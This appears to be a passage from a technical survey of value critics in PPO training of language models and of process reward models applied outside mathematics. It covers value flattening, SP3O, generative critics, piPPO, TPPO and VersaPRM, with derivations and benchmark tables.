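Li and colleagues' first explanation begins with the target that all tokens in a response share when λ = 1, the final reward R. Let v_t be the critic's prediction at token t and v̄ its average prediction over the T tokens. Each error can be written as

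$$v_t-R=(v_t-\bar v)+(\bar v-R)$$

Squaring this and averaging over the tokens gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the deviations from an average add up to zero. What remains is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t-R)^2}_{\text{average loss}}=\underbrace{(\bar v-R)^2}_{\text{mean-fit term}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t-\bar v)^2}_{\text{variance term}}$$

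The first term on the right measures how well the average prediction fits the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, which is zero only when they are all equal.

Suppose a response has four tokens. The policy has a 50% chance of success after each of the first two, and the third token determines whether it succeeds. In a successful response, the true values are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A critic that predicts exactly these values has squared errors of 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0 against the outcome of 1, for an average loss of 0.125. Its average prediction is 0.75, so the mean-fit term is (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625. Every prediction is 0.25 from that average, so the variance term is also 0.0625.

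Half of this perfect critic's loss on this response comes from changes in its predictions, so predicting 0.75 at every token would halve the loss. Li and colleagues describe the variance term as an implicit penalty that pushes the critic towards flat predictions.

### Why the penalty isn't enough to cause flattening

The penalty applies to each response, but a critic trains on many responses. Consider all attempts that pass through a state s with true value V^π(s). If the critic predicts v there, its expected loss is

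$$\mathbb{E}\left[(v-R)^2\mid s\right]=\left(v-V^{\pi}(s)\right)^2+V^{\pi}(s)\left(1-V^{\pi}(s)\right)$$

The last term is the randomness of the outcome, which no prediction can reduce. The rest is smallest when v equals the true value in every state, so a critic that correctly tracks sharp changes has the lowest expected loss, even including the variance penalty. *Start Classifying* (2026), a study of critics' loss functions, also notes that squared error is statistically valid for estimating value, and attributes the practical problem to optimization and calibration. *Le Critique* (2026) similarly describes a single final reward as an unbiased but possibly very noisy sample of the value.

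The four-token example shows how the penalty is offset. Half of all attempts succeed, and in the other half the third token ruins the solution, so the true values in a failed attempt are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.

| Critic | Predictions if the attempt succeeds | Predictions if it fails | Mean-fit term | Variance term | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the true value | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
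| Always predicts the problem's average | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Has memorized each outcome | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tracking critic's predictions rise in successes and fall in failures, which brings its average prediction closer to the outcome in both cases. This reduces the mean-fit term by more than the variance term adds, so its loss is half that of the critic that always predicts 0.5. A critic that predicted 0.75 throughout successes and 0.25 throughout failures would have the same mean-fit term and a variance term of zero. But its predictions would have to differ before the third token, when successes and failures are still identical.

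With limited data, though, the critic can sometimes memorize outcomes, because most partial solutions appear in the training data only once. It could identify a response from its opening words and predict that response's outcome at every token, which would give zero training loss and completely flat predictions. The variance penalty favors this memorization only because the data contain too few other outcomes from similar states to correct it.

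Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) ran into this problem with AlphaGo, the Go program they describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a value network on complete human games, in which successive positions differed by one stone and had the same target, the winner of the game. The network memorized the results, with a squared error of 0.19 on training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the gap nearly vanished, with errors of 0.226 and 0.234. The switch from human games to self-play means that the number of positions per game was not the only change. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises a similar concern, arguing that spreading a fixed amount of experience over more environments leaves fewer samples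 for each and makes value networks rely more on memorization.

Memorized outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues' critic stayed near the problem's average even on data it had trained on. Flat predictions of that kind suggest that the critic had difficulty telling the states of a problem apart. Li and colleagues' second explanation addresses this. Neighboring states share nearly all their text, and the critic's hidden states for them are also similar. If the critic computes its prediction as a weighted sum of a hidden state h_t, the gradient for the weights is

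$$g_t=2\,(v_t-R)\,h_t$$

When two tokens have similar hidden states and the critic errs in the same direction on both, they change the weights in almost the same way during training. The combined updates from thousands of tokens then raise or lower the predictions for a whole stretch of text together. Li and colleagues found that gradients from tokens in the same response were well aligned throughout training, though less so for tokens further apart.

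Critics for agents that work over several turns offer some indirect support. According to *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), differences between turns accounted for a median of about 90% of the variation in a critic's predictions along an attempt. A new turn usually brings in outside information, such as a search result, so states on either side of it should be easier to tell apart. But the study did not measure whether the predictions varied correctly.

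Changing how the critic learns can also help, even when every token in a response still has the same outcome as its target. In *Start Classifying*, the critic predicted probabilities for a range of possible values and trained on slightly blurred targets, and PPO used the average value they implied. On partial solutions to competition problems, this lowered the Brier score, a squared measure of error, by 19.4% relative to an ordinary critic, with reference values estimated from 256 continuations per state. Since the target still repeated across tokens, some of the ordinary critic's error must have come from how it learned. However, the measure pools states from different problems, so it doesn't show whether the new critic was better at following changes within a response.

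### Training the critic on a few separated states

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP3O, applies the critic's loss at only three points in each response: 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The targets and the policy's training rule stay the same, and the critic still makes a prediction at every token.

To measure how well critics followed changes in value, the researchers subtracted each response's average from both the predictions and the MC values. On this measure, SP3O's squared error was lower than ordinary PPO's by 36% at the 30% point, 11% at the 60% point and 21% at the 90% point. SP3O trained its critic at these same points, so the aggregate figures don't measure errors in the text between them, although six example curves also show smaller errors along the whole response. The researchers compared each critic with the MC values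 of its own policy, and the two policies had diverged by then, so one may have been easier to predict.

The improvement more plausibly comes from less repetition among similar states than from a weaker variance penalty. The identity for the squared loss holds for any number of tokens, so predictions at the three chosen points are still penalized for differing from one another, yet the error fell at those points. Training on three, four or eight states per response also gave higher rewards than training on 16 or 64, which came close to ordinary PPO. This fits the repetition explanation, though results varied noticeably between runs.

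The choice of points complicates this explanation. With three fixed points, the 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 45.6% in mathematics, or 44.7% if the points were at 20%, 50% and 80%. With three random points it averaged only 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO's 37.6%, even though random points are usually well separated too. The closest two of three are an eighth of a response apart on average, which is hundreds of tokens in a long solution. Covering the end of the response may also matter, since adding the fourth point in long responses raised accuracy from 44.1% to 45.6% and reduced the rate of repetitive text from 18.3% to 1.1%.

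Policies trained with SP3O did better on average than those trained with PPO or GRPO. Li and colleagues trained all of them on mathematics only, then tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks and six others covering science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model and benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
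| 4 billion parameters, other subjects | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, other subjects | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

For the smaller model, part of the lead over PPO is due to PPO's poor performance, since GRPO also beat it without any critic. The larger model gained about 2 points over PPO in both groups of benchmarks. Its score rose from 27.3% to 31.5% on logic-grid puzzles but fell slightly on a set of school science questions.

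A flat critic, which predicts only the problem's average, may not hurt the policy. When λ = 1, the credit for a token is the final reward minus the critic's prediction. *Le Critique* notes that an inaccurate prediction leaves the average policy update unchanged and only makes individual updates noisier. A flat critic still removes some of that noise, and it gives every token in a response the same credit, much as GRPO does. This may be why ordinary PPO remains competitive. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts, and a critic that predicts problem averages correctly has positive explained variance.

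Li and colleagues argue that the noise matters in practice because each update uses a limited batch of responses. PPO also makes several updates from the same batch and restricts their size, so critic errors can change which updates PPO restricts. In their runs, SP3O's policy updates were smaller and steadier than PPO's for most of training.

The gains outside mathematics are improvements in the policy, which answered those questions without the critic. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the critic's predictions became more accurate in other subjects.

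## Critics that reason in words or see other attempts

A critic may fail to follow a solution's steps because one pass through the network doesn't allow enough computation, or because the partial solution leaves out useful information. The training method may also make changes in value hard to learn, or the critic may have too little information about the policy whose success it predicts. Recent fixes each address one or two of these causes, so their results help show which ones matter.

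### Larger critics fitted to one policy

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary discriminative critics, which output a number in a single pass, become more accurate when they are larger. They trained critics of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the success of one fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. They tuned the training settings for each size and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The test set had 14,190 partial solutions to 1,024 problems, and the reference value for each partial solution came from 16 continuations.

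Average error was similar at every size and varied sharply between seeds. Noise in the reference values adds the same amount to every critic's expected squared error, so it can't have hidden an improvement. It adds at most 0.016, while a discriminative critic's total error on the same kind of problem was 0.067.

### The argument from computational limits

Shan and colleagues suggest that a critic can't compute some value functions in a single pass. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a lot of work in parallel, but the number of steps that can build on earlier ones doesn't grow with the length of the input. Predicting success may take a long chain of such steps. To tell whether the baker solution will recover from "4 × 12 = 46", a critic might have to work out what the policy would write next, then what it would write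 after that, and so on.

In complexity theory, the class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows polynomially with the length of the input. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can solve, so the number of successive steps can't grow with the input. A transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass. Shan and colleagues cite a family of artificial decision problems whose values are as hard to compute as anything in P. If P is larger than TC⁰, no such transformer can compute those values in one pass for inputs of every length. Writing intermediate text removes this limit in principle, because each new token adds another pass that can use the earlier ones.

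The argument assumes that P is larger than TC⁰, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns exact values in the worst case, while a critic only needs good estimates for typical mathematics problems. The artificial problems require computing the value under the best possible policy, whereas a critic predicts the value under the current one. Written reasoning gains its full theoretical power only if its length can grow with the size of the problem, but Shan and colleagues' critics write about 300 tokens and at most 1,024.

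The experiment fits the argument only partly. If the limits of a single pass determined the error, networks of the same size should all have had about the same error. But some seeds did much better than others, so at least the worse runs fell short of what their networks could represent. Noisy training, which affects large and small critics alike, could also explain the lack of improvement with size.

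### Writing an assessment before the score

Shan and colleagues therefore built a generative critic, which writes an assessment before giving its prediction. They call the full method GenAC. The critic's prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, and the policy's size and recent average success rate. It also includes instructions to judge the problem's difficulty, infer the policy's abilities from its text, look for progress, errors and confusion, and then give an integer from 0 to 10. The predicted value is this integer divided by 10.

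The critic first learns to imitate assessments written by GPT-5, a much stronger general model from OpenAI. It then trains by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of the policy's attempts, with the reward

$$R_v = 1-(r-\hat v)^2$$

Here r is the attempt's outcome and v̂ is the critic's prediction. The expected reward is highest when v̂ equals the true value, so the generative critic has the same target as an ordinary critic. The examples from GPT-5 mainly kept the assessments at a stable length. Without them, the squared error was 0.056 instead of 0.051.

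In the same test, generative critics had lower errors than discriminative ones at every size. Their errors also fell as the critics got larger, and varied much less between seeds.

The researchers then sampled several continuations of about 120 tokens for each of 1,024 problems and checked whether each critic gave its highest score to the continuation with the highest MC value.

| Candidates | Guessing | Discriminative critic | Generative critic |
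|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Unlike the critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested, the discriminative critic did better than guessing. It had trained on a fixed policy, and 120-token candidates probably differ more in value than single steps do. As in the earlier test, noise and ties may have affected the results, especially since the generative critic can give only eleven different scores.

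The better critic made a small difference to the policy. With the generative critic, the policy averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks in a single run. With a pretrained discriminative critic, it averaged 50.9% over three runs, the best of which reached 51.2%. GRPO averaged 50.0% over three runs. The researchers estimate that each training iteration with the generative critic takes 2.1 times as much computation as PPO, and VinePPO 4.3 times.

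### Errors on other problems

Shan and colleagues also applied critics trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, to three other sets: MATH-500, a sample from MATH; AIME 2024, 30 harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Problems | Discriminative critic's squared error | Generative critic's squared error | Reduction |
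|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500 | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The generative critic's relative lead was larger on all three unfamiliar sets. But both critics had lower errors on AIME and GPQA than on the kind of problem they were trained on, so absolute error is a poor measure of how difficult the shift was.

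A critic's error depends heavily on how much the true values vary. In Wang and colleagues' TPPO tests, the same policy solved about 8% of AIME 2024 and 54% of MATH-500. Most partial solutions to AIME problems must therefore have values near 0, so a low guess will usually be close. Comparing each critic with a constant prediction of the dataset's average value would show how much the critic had learned about individual solutions.

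The generative critic's prompt may also have given it an advantage. If the prompt included the policy's success rate on the new problems, the generative critic had information about how difficult they were for the policy that the discriminative critic lacked.

### Predicting success requires knowledge of the policy

A strong model can check the mathematics itself, so it might predict success well without special training. Shan and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5 the critic's prompt. The table shows squared errors with and without the policy's size and average success rate in the prompt.

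| Critic | With policy details | Without policy details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| After imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| After also training on outcomes | 0.051 | 0.058 |

GPT-5's error was more than twice that of a much smaller model trained on the policy's outcomes. In the baker problem, GPT-5 could easily check the remark about two and a half trays, but it couldn't predict that this policy succeeds from that point only 30% of the time.

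The difference between the two columns is the clearest evidence that value depends on the policy, since only the description of the policy changes. Adding those two facts reduced GPT-5's error by 21% and the trained critic's by 12%. Training on outcomes had a much larger effect, but it taught the critic both the policy's weaknesses and how to turn an assessment into an accurate probability. Testing a trained critic on a different policy's solutions would help separate these effects.

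### Giving the critic labelled attempts

A critic can also avoid some difficult computation if it is given the results. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this with an algorithm called πPPO. The policy writes eight attempts at each problem, and a program checks their answers. When the critic scores one attempt, it also receives two of the others, each labelled correct or incorrect, with one of each if possible. If all the others failed, it receives two failures and the right answer. The critic still makes its prediction in a single pass, and the policy never receives this extra material.

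Liang and colleagues describe ordinary critics as short of information. They prove that, in principle, extra context can't increase the lowest prediction error a critic can reach. But once the policy, the problem and the partial solution are fixed, the other attempts have no influence on how this one ends:

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid s,\ \text{other attempts})=\Pr(\text{success}\mid s)=V^{\pi}(s)$$

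Other attempts would not help a perfect critic, but they help a real one because they contain information it would otherwise have to work out, such as the right answer and the mistakes the policy tends to make.

The researchers used training problems to compare the predictions of 8-billion-parameter critics trained with PPO and πPPO against values estimated from 256 continuations. The PPO critic's squared error generally rose along the solution, reaching about 0.15 at the last measured position. The πPPO critic's error stayed fairly steady and was about 0.05 at that position.

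They also tested whether each critic could pick the most promising of several partial solutions from separate attempts at the same problem, leaving out sets with nearly equal values. At the last position, accuracy adjusted for guessing was about 50% for πPPO and 15% for PPO. A critic could succeed at this test by recognising an attempt that had already gone wrong. Tracking changes in value within one attempt was harder. In the two most common kinds of reasoning step, predicted and MC changes had a correlation of about 0.2 for πPPO and close to zero for PPO.

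When a critic sees labelled attempts, a low error doesn't show that it can judge reasoning by itself. If one attempt at the baker problem ends in 6 and is labelled "correct", the critic can skip checking the steps and give a high score to any other attempt that reaches 6. Such matching is easiest near the end of a solution, where πPPO had its largest lead. The results are also weak evidence about problems without known answers, because nobody could label the attempts.

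Seeing the right answer doesn't explain all of πPPO's benefit, though. The next table gives the policies' average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks. It includes versions of πPPO with altered context.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| GRPO | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| πPPO | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| πPPO without labels | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| πPPO with two attempts of the same outcome | 43.6 | 48.6 |
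| πPPO with only the right answer | 45.6 | 48.5 |

Giving the critic only the right answer improved on PPO by 2.1 and 0.6 points, while the full method improved on it by 6.8 and 3.7. The critic seems to benefit most from seeing a labelled success next to a labelled failure, which can show where attempts at the problem tend to diverge.

The policies' gains were smaller outside mathematics. On two sets of questions from science and other academic subjects, πPPO averaged 60.5% with the smaller model, against 58.9% for PPO. With the larger model, πPPO averaged 64.7%, PPO 63.8% and GRPO 65.0%. As with SP3O, these scores measure the policy, not the critic.

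### Adding up changes in log-odds

TPPO leaves the critic's information unchanged and alters how it builds its predictions. Wang and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, which relates the change in value after a token to how often that token appears in successful and failed attempts:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}-\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}=\log\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

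The same rule applies to whole steps. In the baker problem, writing "4 × 12 = 48" raises the value from 0.70 to 0.80. The odds of success rise from 2.33 to 4, so successful attempts contain this step 1.7 times as often as failed ones. Writing "4 × 12 = 46" lowers the value to 0.30, so successful attempts contain that step about 0.18 times as often as failed ones.

A TPPO critic outputs one number at each token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. It still learns only from final outcomes, but each output affects every later prediction, so that output's training signal depends on its position in the solution.

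With a fixed policy, this critic correctly predicted the direction of changes in value 52.7% of the time, or 53.9% without the noisiest cases. An ordinary critic with the same loss function reached 50.7% and 51.1%. While the policy was also training, the PPO critic's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 45.9%, and TPPO led by 3.9 to 6.8 points at the last four checkpoints.

Wang and colleagues also compared the sign of each critic's credit with a reference based on MC values. TPPO agreed with the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO did at those checkpoints, but this is weak evidence that its critic tracks steps better. Credit here was the outcome minus the predicted value. TPPO's predictions always lie between 0 and 1, so its credit is positive in every success and negative in every failure. A critic that always predicted 0.5 would give the same signs. An ordinary PPO critic can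 predict a value above 1 in a success or below 0 in a failure, which reverses the sign.

TPPO's policies improved much more than one might expect from its critic's directional accuracy. Average accuracy in mathematics was 41.6% with TPPO and 34.6% with PPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 45.9% and 37.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The loss function also matters. TPPO uses cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does, and a version with squared error deteriorated early in training.

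### Strong policies trained with ordinary critics

Other researchers have trained strong policies with ordinary critics. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) began with a critic failure that came from initialization and had little to do with ranking steps. Critics are often initialized as copies of a reward model trained to score complete responses. Such a model gives low scores to early text because the response is incomplete, so its predictions tend to rise along the response and PPO gives early tokens too much credit. In experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, responses became much shorter and accuracy on AIME was only 5.6%.

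Their repair, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on outcomes from the frozen initial policy. The critic still predicts in one pass from the partial solution alone. VC-PPO reached 48.8% on AIME, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) built on this method and reached 60.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO. Without the critic's initial training, VAPO scored about 11%. VAPO also includes changes unrelated to the critic, so its lead over DAPO doesn't measure the critic's contribution.

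*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) skipped the initial training and used plain PPO with a critic whose value head was randomly initialised. Training was stable, and the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed DeepSeek's R1-Zero version of the same base model on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA after a tenth as many training steps. The two projects used different training data, so the comparison shows that an ordinary critic can support strong training, but not that it was better than GRPO.

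One difference between these methods is how much the policy's credit relies on the critic. The parameter λ controls this:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{\ell=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{\ell}\left(\hat V_{t+\ell+1}-\hat V_{t+\ell}\right)+\lambda^{T-t}\left(r-\hat V_T\right)$$

Here Â_t is the credit for token t, V̂_t the critic's prediction just before that token, T the last token and r the final reward. When λ = 1, the credit is r − V̂_t, which depends on only one prediction. Hu and colleagues used this setting, which may be why their critic needed no initial training. When λ = 0.95, the reward's weight is only 0.006 for a token 100 tokens before the last. Nearly all the credit for that token and earlier ones comes from changes in the critic's predictions.

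Yuan and colleagues trained the critic with λ = 1 but compared several values of λ for the policy. On AIME, the policy scored 41.3% with λ = 0.95 and 29.4% with λ = 1. The lower value relies more on changes in the critic's predictions, which should have hurt accuracy if those changes were pure noise. The higher score therefore suggests that the critic at least partly tracked changes in value, although policy accuracy is only indirect evidence.

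VAPO's advantage over critic-free methods was less consistent in later comparisons with smaller models. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, VAPO scored 45.3% and 47.6%, slightly below DAPO in both cases. Wang and colleagues found that it scored 3.4 and 0.9 points below GRPO. However, Liang and colleagues used a different λ from the original, and researchers may tune competing methods less than their own.

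### Whether training needs accurate step ranking

A critic doesn't seem to need to rank steps accurately to be useful in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues' PPO policies outperformed GRPO even though the critic they tested ranked candidate steps at close to chance. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), notes that language-model training uses critics only to reduce noise in the policy's updates, which even a critic that gives every step the same value can do when λ = 1. Errors that vary systematically with position can do far more harm when λ is lower, as the collapse to 5.6% on AIME shows.

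Better ranking may still help, but how much a critic improves is a poor guide to how much its policy improves. The generative critic ranked candidates much better than the discriminative one, but its policy gained about one point. With a fixed policy, TPPO's critic was only slightly better than guessing, yet its policies gained 7 to 8 points over PPO. These comparisons used different baselines, and some of TPPO's gain may come from its loss function or from keeping predictions between 0 and 1.

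### Comparing the proposed causes

The generative critic provides the best evidence that computation matters, because it had the same target as the discriminative critics and became more accurate as it grew. But its prompt, output format and training algorithm also differed from theirs. The πPPO results show that a single pass can be enough if the critic gets more help. A πPPO critic with 0.6 billion parameters had an explained variance of 0.66, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary PPO critic with 4 billion.

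This supports the information explanation in a practical sense, but the two causes are hard to separate. A labelled success gives the critic an answer it could in principle have computed from the problem. The labelled attempts also show what the current policy tends to do, which may be part of why they help.

Training problems also explain some of the error. TPPO and the method of Li and colleagues, which trains the critic on a few separated states to reduce value flattening, both improved predictions without giving the critic new information. In early runs for *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's improved explained variance from −39 to 0.11. A critic can therefore appear useless just because of its training settings. But TPPO's directional accuracy was still low after its change to the critic,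 so much of the problem remained.

Knowledge of the policy helps most when the critic, like GPT-5, has not been trained on that policy's outcomes. A description of the policy helps a critic trained on those outcomes only a little. Researchers could separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of better information by giving discriminative and generative critics the same labelled attempts and the same description of the policy.

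## Mathematics-trained verifiers applied to law, biology, code and tools

PRMs trained on correctness labels might transfer to new settings more readily than critics do, because the correctness of a step, unlike its value, doesn't depend on the policy. But a step in law or biology can also be wrong because it misstates a legal rule or a fact about cells, and PRMs trained only on mathematics have not been trained on labelled examples of such errors.

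In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested six mathematics-trained PRMs on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They drew 150 questions from each subject, leaving 2,059 after removing 41 duplicates. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Meta, wrote 128 solutions to each question. Four of the PRMs were already public, including Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The researchers trained the other two on PRM800K's human labels, starting one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (LlamaPRM800K) and the other from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics (QwenPRM800K).

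### Weighted majority voting

Most of the results use the weighted variant of best-of-N, also called weighted majority voting, with each solution's lowest step score as its weight. If solution i ends in answer a_i and has weight c_i, the chosen answer is

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} c_i$$

Suppose a policy attempts the baker problem five times and forgets the final division in three of them.

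| Final answer | Lowest step scores | Votes | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.95, 0.30, 0.20 | 3 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 0.90, 0.80 | 2 | 1.70 |

An ordinary majority vote picks 18. Best-of-N also picks 18, because one of the wrong solutions has the highest score. Weighted voting picks 6.

In weighted majority voting, a PRM that gives every solution the same score selects the majority's answer, so even an uninformative PRM can match plain majority voting. Best-of-N with the same PRM would pick a solution at random, and a random solution is usually right less often than the majority's answer.

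Weighted voting also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a lenient PRM gave the two correct solutions 0.95 each and the three wrong ones 0.85 each, its ranking would be perfect, but the wrong answer, 18, would still win by 2.55 to 1.90. A PRM could therefore rank solutions well in an unfamiliar subject and show no gain in weighted voting.

### Gains by subject

The table shows the accuracy of majority voting over 16 solutions, in percent, and how many percentage points weighted voting added. The last column is for VersaPRM, the PRM trained on all 14 subjects.

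| Subject | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Math-Shepherd | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +4.8 | +1.7 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +2.9 | +3.3 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Engineering | 51.7 | +1.5 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Computer science | 55.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Business | 61.3 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +1.3 | +3.2 |
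| Economics | 62.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| Biology | 75.4 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Health | 63.4 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Law | 35.9 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Other | 55.5 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.5 | +3.5 |

Zeng and colleagues report results by subject for five of the six mathematics-trained PRMs. All five gained 2.3 to 3.3 points in physics, which the researchers class as close to mathematics, along with chemistry, engineering and computer science. Across the other nine subjects, the five PRMs gained only 0.1 to 0.9 points on average, compared with 3.3 for VersaPRM.

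The abstract of *VersaPRM* reports gains in law of 7.9 points for VersaPRM and 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. In the detailed results, however, Math-Shepherd gained the 1.3 points and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM only 0.35. With 145 law questions, VersaPRM's gain amounts to between eleven and twelve questions, Math-Shepherd's to about two, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's to about half a question.

Small differences within one subject are weak evidence. If weighted voting changed whether the answer was right on one question in ten, the standard error of the gain would be about 2.6 points for a single subject with 150 questions and about 0.9 points for the nine subjects far from mathematics combined. The overall contrast between VersaPRM and the mathematics-trained PRMs is therefore much more reliable than most of the individual rows.

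In best-of-N selection outside mathematics, the public mathematics PRMs failed to beat majority voting, while VersaPRM beat it in every group of subjects. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of solutions, so the small gains probably aren't explained by PRMs that rank solutions well but score them too leniently. The mathematics PRMs may still have ranked solutions better than chance, because best-of-N ignores how many solutions agree and the ranking has to make up for that to beat majority voting.

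### Labels for fourteen subjects

VersaPRM's training data come from 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, with up to 500 per subject. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and 84,098 remained after the researchers removed those that were too long or had no readable answer. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then looked for the first bad step in each solution. The researchers labeled the steps before it positive and the bad step negative, and discarded everything after it. They ended up with about 440,000 positive and 47,000 negative labels.

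The labelling prompt defined a bad step as one that is incorrect, irrelevant or hard to verify, or that leads nowhere. A true but obscure statement about case law could therefore count as bad, and VersaPRM's scores estimate a mixture of correctness, clarity and usefulness. The prompt also included the right answer to each question, so the labels draw on information that VersaPRM doesn't have when it scores a solution.

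The researchers checked 90 solutions by hand. They agreed with the labelling model on 83% of the solutions it had marked as fully correct and on 70% of those it had marked as containing an error. From this they estimated that about 75% of all the solutions had correct labels. When they tried a simpler prompt without the right answer or the definitions, agreement on the first group fell from 83% to 7%, and the labelling model found errors in nearly every sound solution. The simpler prompt left out both the answer and the definitions, so the test doesn't show which mattered more.

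### Subject coverage, data volume and base model

VersaPRM's lead could come from the range of subjects in its training data or from more training on MMLU-Pro questions and Llama's solutions to them. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on the mathematics part of the new data and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects, with the same question format and source of solutions. The PRM trained on the mixed sample gave higher accuracy outside mathematics and slightly higher accuracy in mathematics. Since the mathematics part has at most 500 questions, the mixed sample probably had only a few dozen per subject. With so little data, the range of subjects evidently mattered more than the amount of training in the new format.

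The base model also affected the results. VersaPRM started from LlamaPRM800K, and the same training worked less well from QwenPRM800K. The researchers think that Qwen's mathematics model lacks the general knowledge needed to benefit from the other subjects. A version trained directly from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without PRM800K, did worse in mathematics but about equally well in the other subjects. Once a PRM had labels from those subjects, the 800,000 human labels on mathematics steps therefore seem to have added almost nothing to its performance in them.

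VersaPRM also outperformed the mathematics-trained PRMs on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so its advantage wasn't limited to the model that generated its training data. On law questions answered by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, VersaPRM improved slightly on majority voting. All these PRMs are discriminative, and *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) extends the comparison to outcome and generative verifiers.

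### Familiar subjects and new ones

Although VersaPRM's training and test questions don't overlap, both cover the same 14 subjects. Its results show that it generalizes to new questions in those subjects, but not whether it would judge a fifteenth subject better than a mathematics-trained PRM would. Training on 13 subjects and measuring accuracy on the one left out would test this directly, but *VersaPRM* reports no such experiment.

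*ContextPRM* (2025) comes somewhat closer. It uses the same training questions and solutions as VersaPRM and also starts from LlamaPRM800K, but changes the input and the labels. Its PRM receives only the question, the previous step and the current step, so it has to judge whether one step follows from the last. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, relabelled the solutions under stricter rules, which also count misreadings of the question and gaps in logic as errors. It found errors in 25% of the solutions that VersaPRM's data marked fully correct. In 57% of the solutions where those data already marked an error, it placed the first error earlier.

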